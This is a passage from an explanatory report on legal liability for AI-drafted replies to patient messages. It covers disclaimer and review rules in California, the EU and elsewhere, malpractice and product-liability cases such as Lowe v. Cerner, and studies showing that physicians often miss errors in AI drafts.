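AB 3030's exemption covers only the disclaimer and contact duties, which "do not apply" when a clinician has read and reviewed a message. The act does not protect the clinician, the hospital or the software company from a negligence claim. A doctor who reads a draft carefully but sends bad advice may still have committed malpractice.

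An early version of the bill would have prevented licensing boards from disciplining clinicians solely for omitting the disclaimer, though it would not have blocked malpractice suits. The Assembly committee proposed removing this protection, reasoning that such exemptions would encourage adoption of the technology at the expense of patient safety.

Adding the disclaimer does not protect a clinic from negligence claims. It states where the advice came from, but reading it does not mean the patient agreed to accept careless advice. A defense lawyer might use it to contest causation, arguing that a patient given the warning and a phone number should have called.

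A missing disclaimer could help a patient's case. California courts can presume negligence when a defendant breaks a safety statute and so causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. A patient harmed by a reply that a clinician signed without reading might argue that she trusted the advice because it carried no warning, and the committee's remarks about skepticism would support her account of the law's purpose. She would still have to persuade the jury that a disclaimer at the top of the message would have changed what she did.

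### Other rules that depend on human involvement

How AB 3030 applies depends on whether a person reviewed a particular message, while other rules depend on whether the software makes review possible or whether the reviewer has any real influence.

US device law concentrates on the software's design. Since 2016, a federal statute has excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exclusion. The software must meet four criteria:

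- It does not analyze medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
- It displays or analyzes medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

None of the criteria mentions patient messages. Whether the exclusion applies hardly matters for a draft that only reschedules an appointment, because it makes no recommendation about disease. If a draft suggests rest for a swollen calf, it does make such a recommendation, and the product that generated it could fall under the exclusion if it met every criterion. The product would have difficulty meeting the fourth, because a draft typically comes without its reasons or sources. The clinician can compare the draft with the patient's message, but this doesn't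 show the basis for the recommendation.

Urgency makes the exclusion harder to obtain. According to an article in the National Law Review, the FDA will consider how time-critical the clinician's decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether independent review is possible. A possible blood clot, for example, needs attention the same day. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, connects the guidance with automation bias in its title, and this bias is likely to appear when a clinician has a full inbox.

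Software that sends automated replies does not qualify for the exclusion, because its recommendations go to the patient rather than to a professional. It is still a device only if it meets the general definition of one, and even then the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products. Under the guidance, the FDA's existing digital health policies continue to apply to device software for patients and caregivers.

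In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, including explicit consent, and sets stricter conditions for decisions that rely on health data. EU data protection authorities have said more than California about what human involvement means. Their guidelines, first adopted in 2017, require meaningful oversight rather than "a token gesture", by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Under the UK's version of the rule, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

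By that test, six seconds spent on a draft would be unlikely to count as human involvement. But Article 22 covers decisions, and most replies to patients contain advice or information. A software-generated message telling a patient that she did not qualify for an urgent appointment would look much more like a decision with significant effects. The article therefore probably applies to few drafts, though it could apply to an automated system that sorts patients by urgency. The EU's Court of Justice widened the article's reach in 2023, when it held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. A patient might try the same argument against a hospital whose staff approve nearly every draft.

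Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias, and to disregard or override that output. A separate article requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

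Drafting software would usually be high-risk, and so subject to those duties, only if it were a medical device that needs an outside assessment under EU law or if it triaged patients for emergency care. Software sold to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment often needs such an assessment, so its classification depends heavily on how the vendor describes its purpose. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties, so they do not yet bind a hospital like the one in Groningen.

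The closest European rule to AB 3030 is in Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires a label on AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The label is not required if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This rule does not cover private messages to patients, but it links review to responsibility, which AB 3030 does not do explicitly.

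### The calf-pain message without a reviewer

Suppose the software sends the patient with the swollen calf the same advice to rest for a week, and no clinician sees it first. Under AB 3030 the message should begin with a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. If she follows the advice and the clot reaches her lungs, she has no signer to sue. Her own doctor could be liable for agreeing to let the software answer, but probably not for the wording, because they never saw her question and did not know about the reply.

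The health system is her most promising defendant. She could claim that it was negligent in choosing, testing or configuring the software, or in letting it answer clinical questions without review. To hold it vicariously liable, she would have to show that an employee was careless, perhaps the manager who switched off review for musculoskeletal complaints after a week of testing. If the message appeared to come from her doctor, she might also argue that the health system presented the software as speaking for its medical staff, though a proper disclaimer would weaken that argument.

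It is unclear which standard the court would apply. The patient's lawyer would argue that anyone who offers a patient medical advice must meet the standard of a competent clinician, in which case the bad advice would largely prove the breach. The hospital would argue that the court should judge its decision to use the software. It might produce evidence that the system made fewer serious mistakes than tired staff did, and argue that one failure does not make the decision unreasonable. To rebut this, the patient would need test results and error rates that only the hospital and the vendor hold.

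She could also sue the vendor for negligence or a defective product, though software raises difficulties for product claims. HeartWise escaped the negligence claim in *Sampson* largely because its contract left medical judgment to the clinic's doctors. The vendor would lose that defense here because no doctor exercised any judgment. The vendor might blame the hospital instead, especially if their contract required a clinician to review each message.

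Neither company could avoid liability in California by blaming the model. CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026), a page on a vetoed bill, summarizes existing state law that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The patient would still have to show causation and either negligence or a defect.

### Whether software may give clinical advice

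Licensing law raises a separate objection to the automated reply. The Medical Board of California's August *Legislative Analysis* (2026) states that only a licensed natural person may practice medicine in the state and that AI may not diagnose or treat a patient. Doctors may use AI as a tool, and they may treat patients through messages alone if that meets the standard of care. So the board has no objection in principle to a signed reply, but an automated reply that tells a patient her leg is strained and should be rested looks much like diagnosis and treatment by software.

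A language model has no license that a medical board could suspend. In practice, the board would have to act against a physician who took part or seek a court order against the organization for unlicensed practice.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a more specific rule, AB 1979, on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). The statute, which GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces, bars health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for licensed professionals. It also bars them from using AI to direct unlicensed staff in such work, so a clinic could not avoid the rule by having a receptionist pass on the model's advice about the calf.

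AB 1979 exempts communication that involves no professional judgment, such as reminders, notices that a record has changed, and help for patients looking for information. The limits of this exemption will matter for Ask Emmie, Epic's portal assistant, which Sutter Health already offers in California. The exemption seems to cover finding a patient's last cholesterol result for her, but probably not advising her whether a swollen leg can wait. The Medical Board's August analysis lists Epic among the bill's opponents.

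It was unclear whether the act prohibits any AI that hospitals or clinics now use, according to Mercury News reporting cited by the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal in *New California Law Bars AI From Independently Performing Medical Tasks*. Spokespeople for the bill's author and for the nurses' union that sponsored it gave no examples of such AI.

### Rules and pilots elsewhere

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews certain prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Physicians check an initial batch of renewals in each class of drug, after which the system can approve routine ones without a clinician. The pilot does not show that an ordinary clinic could send automated clinical replies, because it operates under a special agreement with the state and renewing a prescription is a narrower task than answering whatever a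 patient asks.

Other states require human review, but with different consequences. A Texas law in force since September 2025 allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's record, if they review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it. A Texas doctor whose AI draft suggested a diagnosis might therefore have to review the draft and also disclose the AI, while AB 3030 would not require disclosure from a California doctor who reviewed the same draft. Illinois set stricter rules for mental health care in August 2025. AI may not conduct therapeutic communication with clients, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it generates.

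California considered a comparable rule for psychotherapy, SB 903, in 2026. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom vetoed the bill because its broad definitions would have harmed legitimate clinical tools. He signed SB 503, which from January 2027 requires health care providers and developers to look for and reduce bias in clinical decision support systems, whether or not a clinician reviews each output. Another new law, AB 1609, requires large businesses to disclose their customer service chatbots but exempts hospital communications about care.

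The table compares the position of the two kinds of message, with California as the example for state law.

| Issue | Signed reply | Automated reply |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer and contact instructions (AB 3030) | No duty if a licensed or certified provider read and reviewed it | Mandatory if it concerns the patient's health |
| Clinical judgment (AB 1979, from January 2027) | The organization must take reasonable steps to preserve the clinician's ability to use independent judgment | Unlawful if the task legally requires a professional license |
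| Likely defendants | The signer and the signer's employer, possibly the vendor | The health system and the vendor |
| Main question on breach | Would a competent clinician have given this advice? | Unsettled: the quality of the advice, or the decision to send it without review |
| FDA exclusion for decision support | Possible if the clinician can review the basis for the recommendation | Unavailable, because the recommendation goes to the patient |
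| GDPR Article 22 | Relevant if the message contains a significant decision and the review was a token one | Relevant if the message contains a significant decision |
| EU AI Act Article 14, once in application | Only if the software is high-risk | Only if the software is high-risk |

### The criticism that the exemption rewards nominal review

A hospital can avoid disclaimers by having a clinician look at each draft, however briefly. Metnick and colleagues, who advise health care companies at the law firm Sheppard Mullin, urge their clients not to let review become a rubber stamp. They also relay the concern that the exemption for reviewed messages could give patients a false sense of security. A patient who knows that California requires a warning on AI messages might reasonably take a missing warning to mean that a person wrote the reply, or at least thought about it.

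The exemption is also hard to police. Regulators often depend on complaints, but a patient who receives a reply that a clinician signed without reading sees no disclaimer and has no reason to suspect that AI was involved. The evidence is in the hospital's own logs, and a clinic that signs drafts unread will probably never have to explain the practice unless an injury leads a lawyer or a regulator to examine those logs.

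Defenders of the exemption can reply that if every message carried a disclaimer, patients would soon learn to skip it, as people skip cookie notices, and would miss it on a message that nobody had checked. Keeping the disclaimer for unreviewed messages makes it rarer and more informative. The exemption also gives hospitals a reason to keep paying clinicians to read drafts when they might otherwise automate the whole exchange.

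This argument works well against a proposal for one uniform label, but less well against the April 2024 version of AB 3030, which would have used different wording for reviewed and unreviewed messages. Patients might have ignored both labels, but those who read them could have told the two apart. Each signed reply would also have stated that a human had reviewed it, and a clinician might hesitate to send that statement with a draft they had not read. UC San Diego's drafts already ended with a similar line.

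In 2026, legislators considered requiring better review instead. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (May 2026) describes an earlier text of AB 1979 that would have required clinics to ensure that a licensed professional "exercises independent professional judgment when reviewing and approving" a decision based on AI output. The requirement covered patient education and other communication that calls for professional expertise, which would have included many signed replies. Hospital and physician groups were among those who opposed that text.

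The enacted version requires only "reasonable steps" to ensure that the clinician "retains the ability" to exercise such judgment. Holland & Knight's summary overstates this as a requirement that the clinician exercise it. A health system that gave its nurses three hundred drafts an hour could hardly claim that they retained the ability to judge them. But if it gave them enough time and access to the chart, it would probably comply even if a nurse approved the advice about the calf immediately, without opening the chart.

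## The view that hospitals and vendors should carry more of the responsibility

The health system chooses the drafting software and decides how many messages each clinician must answer and how much time they have. The vendor supplies the model, and the vendor or the hospital's technical staff write the prompt. The reply goes out under the name of the nurse who signs it, even though she controls none of this.

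Critics of sign-off conclude that it puts the blame on the person least able to prevent the error. A clinician who notices a bad draft protects one patient, while a hospital can protect everyone who writes in by adding past diagnoses to the prompt or switching off drafting for messages about chest pain and swollen legs. The critics want hospitals and vendors to pay for more of the harm because they can do more to reduce it. Their argument still allows a claim against a clinician who ignored an obvious danger.

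### The moral crumple zone

The best-known name for this complaint, the "moral crumple zone", comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people who had limited control over an automated system end up taking the blame when it fails. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in Elish's version the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and the technology is protected.

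One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a key tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the clogged filters that set off the accident.

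Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots took over and stalled the plane. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. US aviation rules make the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft, even though software controls most of the flight. Sign-off puts a clinician in a similar position, with full formal authority over a message that software wrote.

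Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose, so technicians repeated the treatment. Blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain, and that investigators had traced the fault before the press covered it. Operators seem more likely to become a moral crumple zone when they had some chance to intervene, as a clinician with a draft on the screen always does.

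The label does not fit every bad signed reply. In the calf-pain example, blaming the doctor is fair because the patient's message itself showed the danger. The label fits better when the warning sign is deep in the chart and the clinic allows a minute per message. Elish also says she is writing about cultural perceptions of blame, not legal liability, although she expects these perceptions to influence the law.

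### The burden of following and overriding

Doctors who use AI can err by accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice. Christopher Myers, a professor at the Johns Hopkins Carey Business School, and two co-authors examined this problem in "Calibrating AI Reliance", a 2025 opinion article in *JAMA Health Forum*. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), they argue that health care expects doctors to rely on AI to reduce errors while holding them responsible for knowing when to override it. Myers calls the result "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians".

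A doctor reviewing a drafted message can accept bad advice, as in the calf-pain example, or reject good advice. Suppose the draft in that example had told the patient to come in that day, but the doctor, tired of overcautious drafts, deleted the sentence. The hospital's logs might then show that the doctor had overruled correct advice, which would be damaging evidence at trial.

The article cites research in which people consistently saw physicians as more liable than health care organizations, vendors or regulators when AI contributed to harm. Myers and his co-authors want organizations to take on more of the work, for example by giving doctors checklists for evaluating AI output, tracking patients' outcomes, and offering simulation training where mistakes hurt nobody.

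Their argument concerns AI advice in general, and a draft is easier to override than a diagnosis from an opaque image-reading system because the clinician can write a different reply. But the proposal to track outcomes suits drafts well. A nurse seldom learns what happened to a patient after a reply, while a hospital can compare thousands of drafts with later emergency visits and tell its staff where the model tends to fail.

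### What happened in earlier software cases

Mello and Guha screened 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, inside and outside medicine, to learn how courts might treat injuries involving AI. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published their review, *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, in January 2024.

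The medical claims fell into three groups. In the first, patients blamed defects in software that hospitals used to manage care or resources, such as systems for ordering drugs. In the second, a clinician had consulted software before making a care decision, as in the *Sampson* heart-screening case. The third involved software inside medical devices. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, for example, a patient received a lethal dose of morphine after someone reprogrammed an infusion pump incorrectly.

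A claim over a signed reply would resemble the cases in which a clinician consulted software, because the draft proposes advice and the clinician decides whether to send it. But a claim that the inbox hid part of the patient's message or attached a draft to the wrong chart would be more like the cases about software for managing care.

Patients in these cases faced several obstacles. Courts hesitated to apply product liability to software because it is intangible. In one non-medical case, a court dismissed design-defect claims because it held that algorithms are not products, and added that liability could infringe free speech. Federal law also blocks some state injury claims over devices that the FDA has cleared, which is known as preemption. Most states require a patient who sues a manufacturer to show that a safer design was reasonably available. That is hard to show for a language model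 whose inner workings neither the patient nor her expert can inspect.

A patient who sues the clinician may also struggle, because a model may work well for most patients and badly for a few, which makes it hard to prove that the clinician should have known its output was unreliable for that patient. This matters less for drafted messages, because a court can judge the advice itself.

In slides from *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello asks whether a developer owes patients any duty when a human makes the final decision. Courts have not settled this question. If they decide that developers owe no duty, the clinician's signature would protect the vendor completely.

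Fifty-one decisions are a small and selective sample, since few negligent injuries lead to claims and many claims settle without a ruling. Mello and Guha found that courts did not distinguish AI from conventional software, so rulings about drug-ordering screens could also be applied to language models, which work very differently.

### Four risk factors applied to message drafts

Mello and Guha propose that hospitals assess the liability risk of each AI tool by four factors.

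**The likelihood and nature of errors** depend on the model, its training data, the task and how the tool fits into clinical work. Drafting is an open-ended task, since patients can ask about anything. A model without access to clinic notes will make errors of omission, which are harder to spot than a wrong drug name. Mello's slides also count a clinician's rejection of a correct output as an error.

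According to Mello and Guha, the chance of catching an error before it does harm depends on how much time people have and how much they can see of what the tool is doing. AI drafts do well on time because nothing goes out until a clinician acts, but the clinician often cannot tell what information the model received. The patient may also catch an error if she notices that the reply ignores something she wrote, though she may trust it because her doctor signed it.

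**The harm from an uncaught error** varies more for drafts than for most medical software. The same tool may draft replies about parking and about chest pain. Rating the tool by its average message would make it look safe, so a hospital would do better to rate each type of message separately.

A signed reply leaves a written record and a named signer, which helps an injured patient prove her case against the clinician and obtain compensation. Proving a case against the vendor is much harder. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello suggests that tools with a person in the loop may be more likely to make hospitals and clinicians liable, because the error may involve the interaction between the person and the software. Human review could therefore make a reply safer while increasing the signer's share of the liability.

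### The hospital's liability

The simplest way to make a hospital pay is to hold it vicariously liable for the signer's negligence. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes this position for assistive AI generally, in which a physician who negligently follows a flawed recommendation also exposes the employer to a malpractice suit. Most US physicians now work as employees, so this covers many signed replies. A doctor who owns a practice or works at a hospital as an independent contractor may not have an employer to share the damages.

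Vicarious liability does little to address the critics' main complaint, because the case still centers on whether the signer or another employee was careless. The signer may also bear consequences that an employer cannot take over. In the United States, for example, malpractice payments made on behalf of a named practitioner go into a federal database that hospitals check when they hire.

Many states also allow a patient to sue a hospital for its own negligence, such as failing to maintain equipment. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, which Mello and Guha discuss, the plaintiffs alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. They could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice because the software handled administrative functions.

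With drafted replies, a patient might accuse the hospital of adopting the tool without testing it, changing the prompt without checking the results, or giving staff too little time to review. Mello raises a further possibility with a hypothetical case in which a sepsis alert fails to warn a nurse about a patient with unusual baseline readings, and asks what the hospital had told the nurse about the tool's performance. Similarly, a hospital that knew its drafts often underestimated leg swelling but never told its clinicians would be in serious legal trouble.

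As with an automated reply, the hospital holds most of the evidence for such a claim, and it creates some of that evidence when it audits its drafts. Avoiding audits would still be a poor strategy, because the patient could argue that a reasonable hospital would have monitored the tool. She would also have to show that better monitoring would probably have prevented this particular reply.

### Lowe v. Cerner

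The most useful precedent for a claim against a vendor is *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit about software a surgeon used to order care.

In April 2016, Dr. Alexandria Booth removed the gallbladder of Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnea, at Virginia Hospital Center. She wanted a monitor to track his blood oxygen continuously overnight, and entered the order at 4:34 p.m. She chose "daily" for the frequency and "once" for the recurrence from the drop-down menus. She did not know that "once" triggered a default start time of 10:00 the next morning, which the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy. The order screen still displayed 4:34 p.m., and the hospital could not change this because Cerner had built it into the software.

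The software then moved the order to a list of 30 orders awaiting her signature. The correct start time appeared in the last entry, and she would have had to scroll through several screens to see it. The software let her sign all 30 orders at once, and she did. Taylor had no continuous monitoring overnight. At about 10:30 the next morning, Booth found him in respiratory distress, and he suffered permanent brain damage.

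Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and Booth's employer, and sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial court ruled for Cerner without a trial, partly because the hospital had configured the software. Yeary (2020), writing on a drug and device law blog, stressed that the hospital had used the system for six years before the injury.

The appeals court reversed the decision by two votes to one. It held that a jury could find that the misleading start time and the option to approve orders without viewing their details were design defects. Lowe's experts had identified published usability standards for health record software that Cerner's design arguably violated. The majority also held that an injury can have several legal causes under Virginia law, so Lowe did not have to rule out mistakes by Booth or the nurses. To escape liability by blaming them, Cerner would have to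 show that its own negligence had not contributed to the injury "in the slightest degree". Lowe could also argue that Cerner had failed to warn users, because a physician elsewhere had reported a similar problem in 2009.

Judge Wilkinson dissented, calling it a "many hands" case in which Booth and the nurses had made the immediate mistakes. He thought Lowe had sued Cerner because it had "a deep pocket", and he warned that such suits could discourage companies from developing technology that makes care safer.

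*Lowe* helps patients because the surgeon's signature did not end the case against the vendor. A patient could make a similar argument if an inbox let clinicians send drafts without displaying the whole message, or falsely implied that the model had read the full chart. The comparison is weaker if the draft was simply wrong. Lowe's experts could point to a specific screen with a wrong time on it, whereas a patient who received bad advice from a language model may have only the advice to point to. The opinion is also unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, and the court sent the case back for trial without finding Cerner liable. No trial result appears to be public.

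*Lowe* also did not settle whether software counts as a product in American law. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) reports that most US decisions suggest computerized information is not a product, but treats *Lowe* as a sign that the debate remains open.

### Licenses and indemnity

A vendor can write into its license that the hospital's clinicians make all final decisions about patients. HeartWise won its negligence argument in *Sampson* partly because of such a clause. The clause cannot waive the patient's rights, because she never signed the license, but it helps the vendor establish what each party agreed to do. If the vendor promised only to supply text for review and the hospital promised to review it, a court may conclude that the vendor was not responsible for judging the advice. The vendor can also argue that the clinician made an independent decision between the draft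 and the injury.

This protection has limits. In an interview with Stanford Medicine, Mello said that courts have historically refused to enforce product makers' disclaimers of liability for personal injury. A license that assigns review to clinicians would also be less convincing if the vendor marketed the tool as a way to answer messages in seconds.

Hospitals can also use contracts to divide liability with developers. An indemnity clause obliges one party to cover another's losses, and Mello and Guha suggest that developers should pay for errors in the model's output while hospitals pay for errors from poor deployment or misuse. They also recommend requiring the developer to carry a minimum amount of insurance, since a company without money can't honor a promise to pay. Mello and Guha wrote in 2024 that hospitals were in a buyer's market and could demand such terms. This may be less true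 of drafted replies, because a hospital whose records already run on one company's software cannot easily buy its inbox software from another.

A contract clause that separates output errors from misuse would be hard to apply to a signed reply. In the calf-pain example, the hospital would say that the model gave dangerous advice, the vendor would say that a six-second review was misuse, and both would be right. Unless the contract defines adequate review, the clinician's conduct would become the main issue in a dispute between the hospital and the vendor.

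### Product liability reform

The European Union has gone furthest in making software companies liable. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Some summaries give the start date as December 10 because they follow the directive's original wording, which *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected.

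A patient suing under the directive must prove a defect and a causal link to her injury, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). She does not have to show that anyone was careless. A product is generally defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). These rules address the obstacles that Mello and Guha found in American cases. Under Article 13, the vendor remains fully liable to the patient when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm, so a clinician's careless sign-off would not reduce the patient's claim against the vendor.

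Sign-off could still matter in deciding whether the product was defective. A vendor might argue that people are entitled to expect less from a draft because a clinician is supposed to check it. The patient could answer that hurried review is foreseeable and that a safe product would allow for it. The vendor might also argue that the draft is information, which the directive does not treat as a product, but the software that generated it is clearly covered.

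Older software stays under the old rules, although Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update may bring it under the new ones. Vendors often replace their language models, so this exception could matter a great deal. National laws were also running late. Only Hungary had adopted its legislation by June 2026, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on December 4 that Ireland had not yet published a draft. National law still governs fault-based claims because the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026).

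The UK has not changed its law. In October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI as products. Its consultation runs until January 14, 2027, and the Commission expects to report late that year.

In the United States, two Senate bills from 2025 would move the law in opposite directions. The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and unreasonably dangerous defects. In some cases, a court could infer a defect from the circumstances of an accident, without proof of exactly what went wrong. The bill would also ban contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. It would do less to make hospitals pay, because organizations that use an AI system would be liable mainly if they substantially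 modified or intentionally misused it. If a hospital edited the system's prompt in a way the vendor anticipated, that would not count as substantial modification. However, the hospital could be liable in the vendor's place if the vendor could not be sued or was insolvent.

Senator Lummis's *RISE Act of 2025* would protect developers when a licensed professional uses their AI to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documentation, including most of the instructions given to the model, and explain the product's known limitations. A developer that acted recklessly would lose the protection. According to a press release from her office, professionals would keep the duty to verify AI output and stand behind their advice. Sign-off would thus become part of the vendor's legal defense. But the bill defines a professional as someone who "exercises independent professional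 judgment" when using such tools, so a patient might argue that a clinician who signed a message without reading it did not qualify. Both bills were still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's pages on the *AI LEAD Act* and the *RISE Act*.

### Objections to shifting the responsibility

Some experts think developers should not carry more of the responsibility when a clinician stays in charge. According to *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions*, Abràmoff and colleagues hold that a clinician who uses AI only as an assistant is at fault for any resulting mistake. AI-drafted replies are designed for this kind of use.

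Shared responsibility could also leave the patient worse off. She can now sue the clinician who signed the message and usually that clinician's employer. If the law made the clinician less responsible before it made vendors easier to sue, the hospital could blame the model, the vendor could blame the hospital's prompt, and she might recover nothing. *Lowe* partly answers this concern, because Virginia law allows several parties to be liable for the same injury. Reformers could avoid the problem by adding defendants without releasing the clinician, but that would give clinicians little relief.

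Defenders of the current rules can also point out that employers and insurers often pay already, so the financial burden on individual clinicians may be smaller than "moral crumple zone" implies. That is a fair point, but it does not address the complaint that hospitals and vendors have too little reason to fix their systems, particularly when the vendor contributes nothing to the settlement.

Finally, a clinician who bears no risk may read less carefully. Inattention is already a problem under the current rules. AHRQ, the federal agency for research on health care quality, warns that clinicians may review AI output less carefully because hospitals introduce these tools to reduce mental effort. There seems to be no direct evidence that lower liability would make this worse. A clinician who signed carelessly would still face a licensing board, an employer and her own conscience. The threat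 of a lawsuit can improve her review only if she has time to read the draft and could recognize an error in it.

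## Whether clinicians catch the errors in drafts

Any legal rule that rewards human review is based on the assumption that clinicians usually notice errors in the drafts they read. The direct evidence comes mainly from simulations. In the simulation most like a working inbox, each error the researchers planted was missed by most of the physicians.

### Planted errors in a simulated inbox

Biro and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 practicing primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each reviewed and edited 18 AI-generated replies to common patient messages, and four of the drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice about Covid-19 vaccination. A third failed to address urgent signs of a possible blood clot, as in the calf-pain example. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message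 about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

*Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, describes 20 physicians who reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing four errors. Each error was missed by at least 65% of them, and between 35% and 45% sent the flawed drafts without any edits. Five flagged the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four errors. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

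If at least 65% of the physicians missed an error and at most 45% sent the draft unedited, then at least 20%, or four physicians, edited the draft but left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer checked the medical advice. A hospital that used its editing rate to show that its clinicians review drafts properly would be counting some edited replies that still contained errors.

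The sample was small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true miss rate among similar physicians could plausibly be from about 43% to 82%. The patients were also fictional, which could have made the physicians less careful, because nobody could be harmed, or more careful, because they knew researchers would examine their replies. More than a fifth of the drafts contained a planted error, and a hospital would probably withdraw a product that made so many serious mistakes.

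The study also had no control group of physicians answering the same messages without drafts. Some of the 20 might have mistaken the ketoacidosis for a stomach bug even without a draft, so the results do not show how many of the misses the drafts caused.

An older experiment compared prescribing errors with and without software alerts. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe for nine fictional patients. For each patient, one of the requested drugs was dangerous. Without alerts, the students missed 49.1% of these errors. They missed 8.3% when the software correctly flagged the dangerous drug. They missed 77.8% when it failed to flag the dangerous drug and wrongly flagged a safe one, even though the researchers had told them to check the alerts against a drug reference.

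Faulty software therefore added almost 29 percentage points to a miss rate that was close to half. But the software could still reduce misses overall. If it flags a share *p* of the dangerous drugs, the students miss 8.3*p* + 77.8(1 − *p*) percent of them, which is below 49.1% when *p* is above about 0.41. This calculation ignores false alarms, which led students to withhold a safe drug in 64.3% of the scenarios that had one. A drafting tool could similarly make replies safer on average while making its own errors harder to catch.

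### Why vigilance falls as drafts improve

Checking drafts takes effort, and when the tool is reliable, checking rarely finds an error. Suppose a nurse signs 20 drafts a day. If 1% are dangerous, she will see one about once a week, but if only 0.1% are, she will see one about every ten working weeks. After reading so many safe drafts in between, she will come to expect that the next one is safe too.

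Researchers who study how people work with machines call the resulting drop in monitoring "complacency". *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a scale for measuring it, cites research linking complacency to highly reliable systems, especially those that do not explain their behavior. In one experiment it describes, people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

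*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors when they are handling several tasks at the end of a shift. Clinicians who answer messages in the evening may fit this description, but the evidence on workload is mixed. Lyell and colleagues interrupted the students during some of the nine scenarios and gave them longer drug lists in others, and neither change affected automation bias.

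People can miss things more often when they are rare, even when no machine gives advice. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If the same pattern holds for drafts, physicians would miss a larger share of errors in a real inbox, where errors are rarer, than in Biro's simulation.

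However, this pattern may not fully apply to clinicians. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which the effect depended on feedback. In a task about spotting road hazards, for example, participants missed a larger share of hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they learned after each attempt whether they had been right. Repeatedly being told there was no hazard apparently made them slower to report one. Clinicians seldom learn how a reply turned out, so they may be less prone to this effect but also seldom discover what they have missed.

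### Errors of omission

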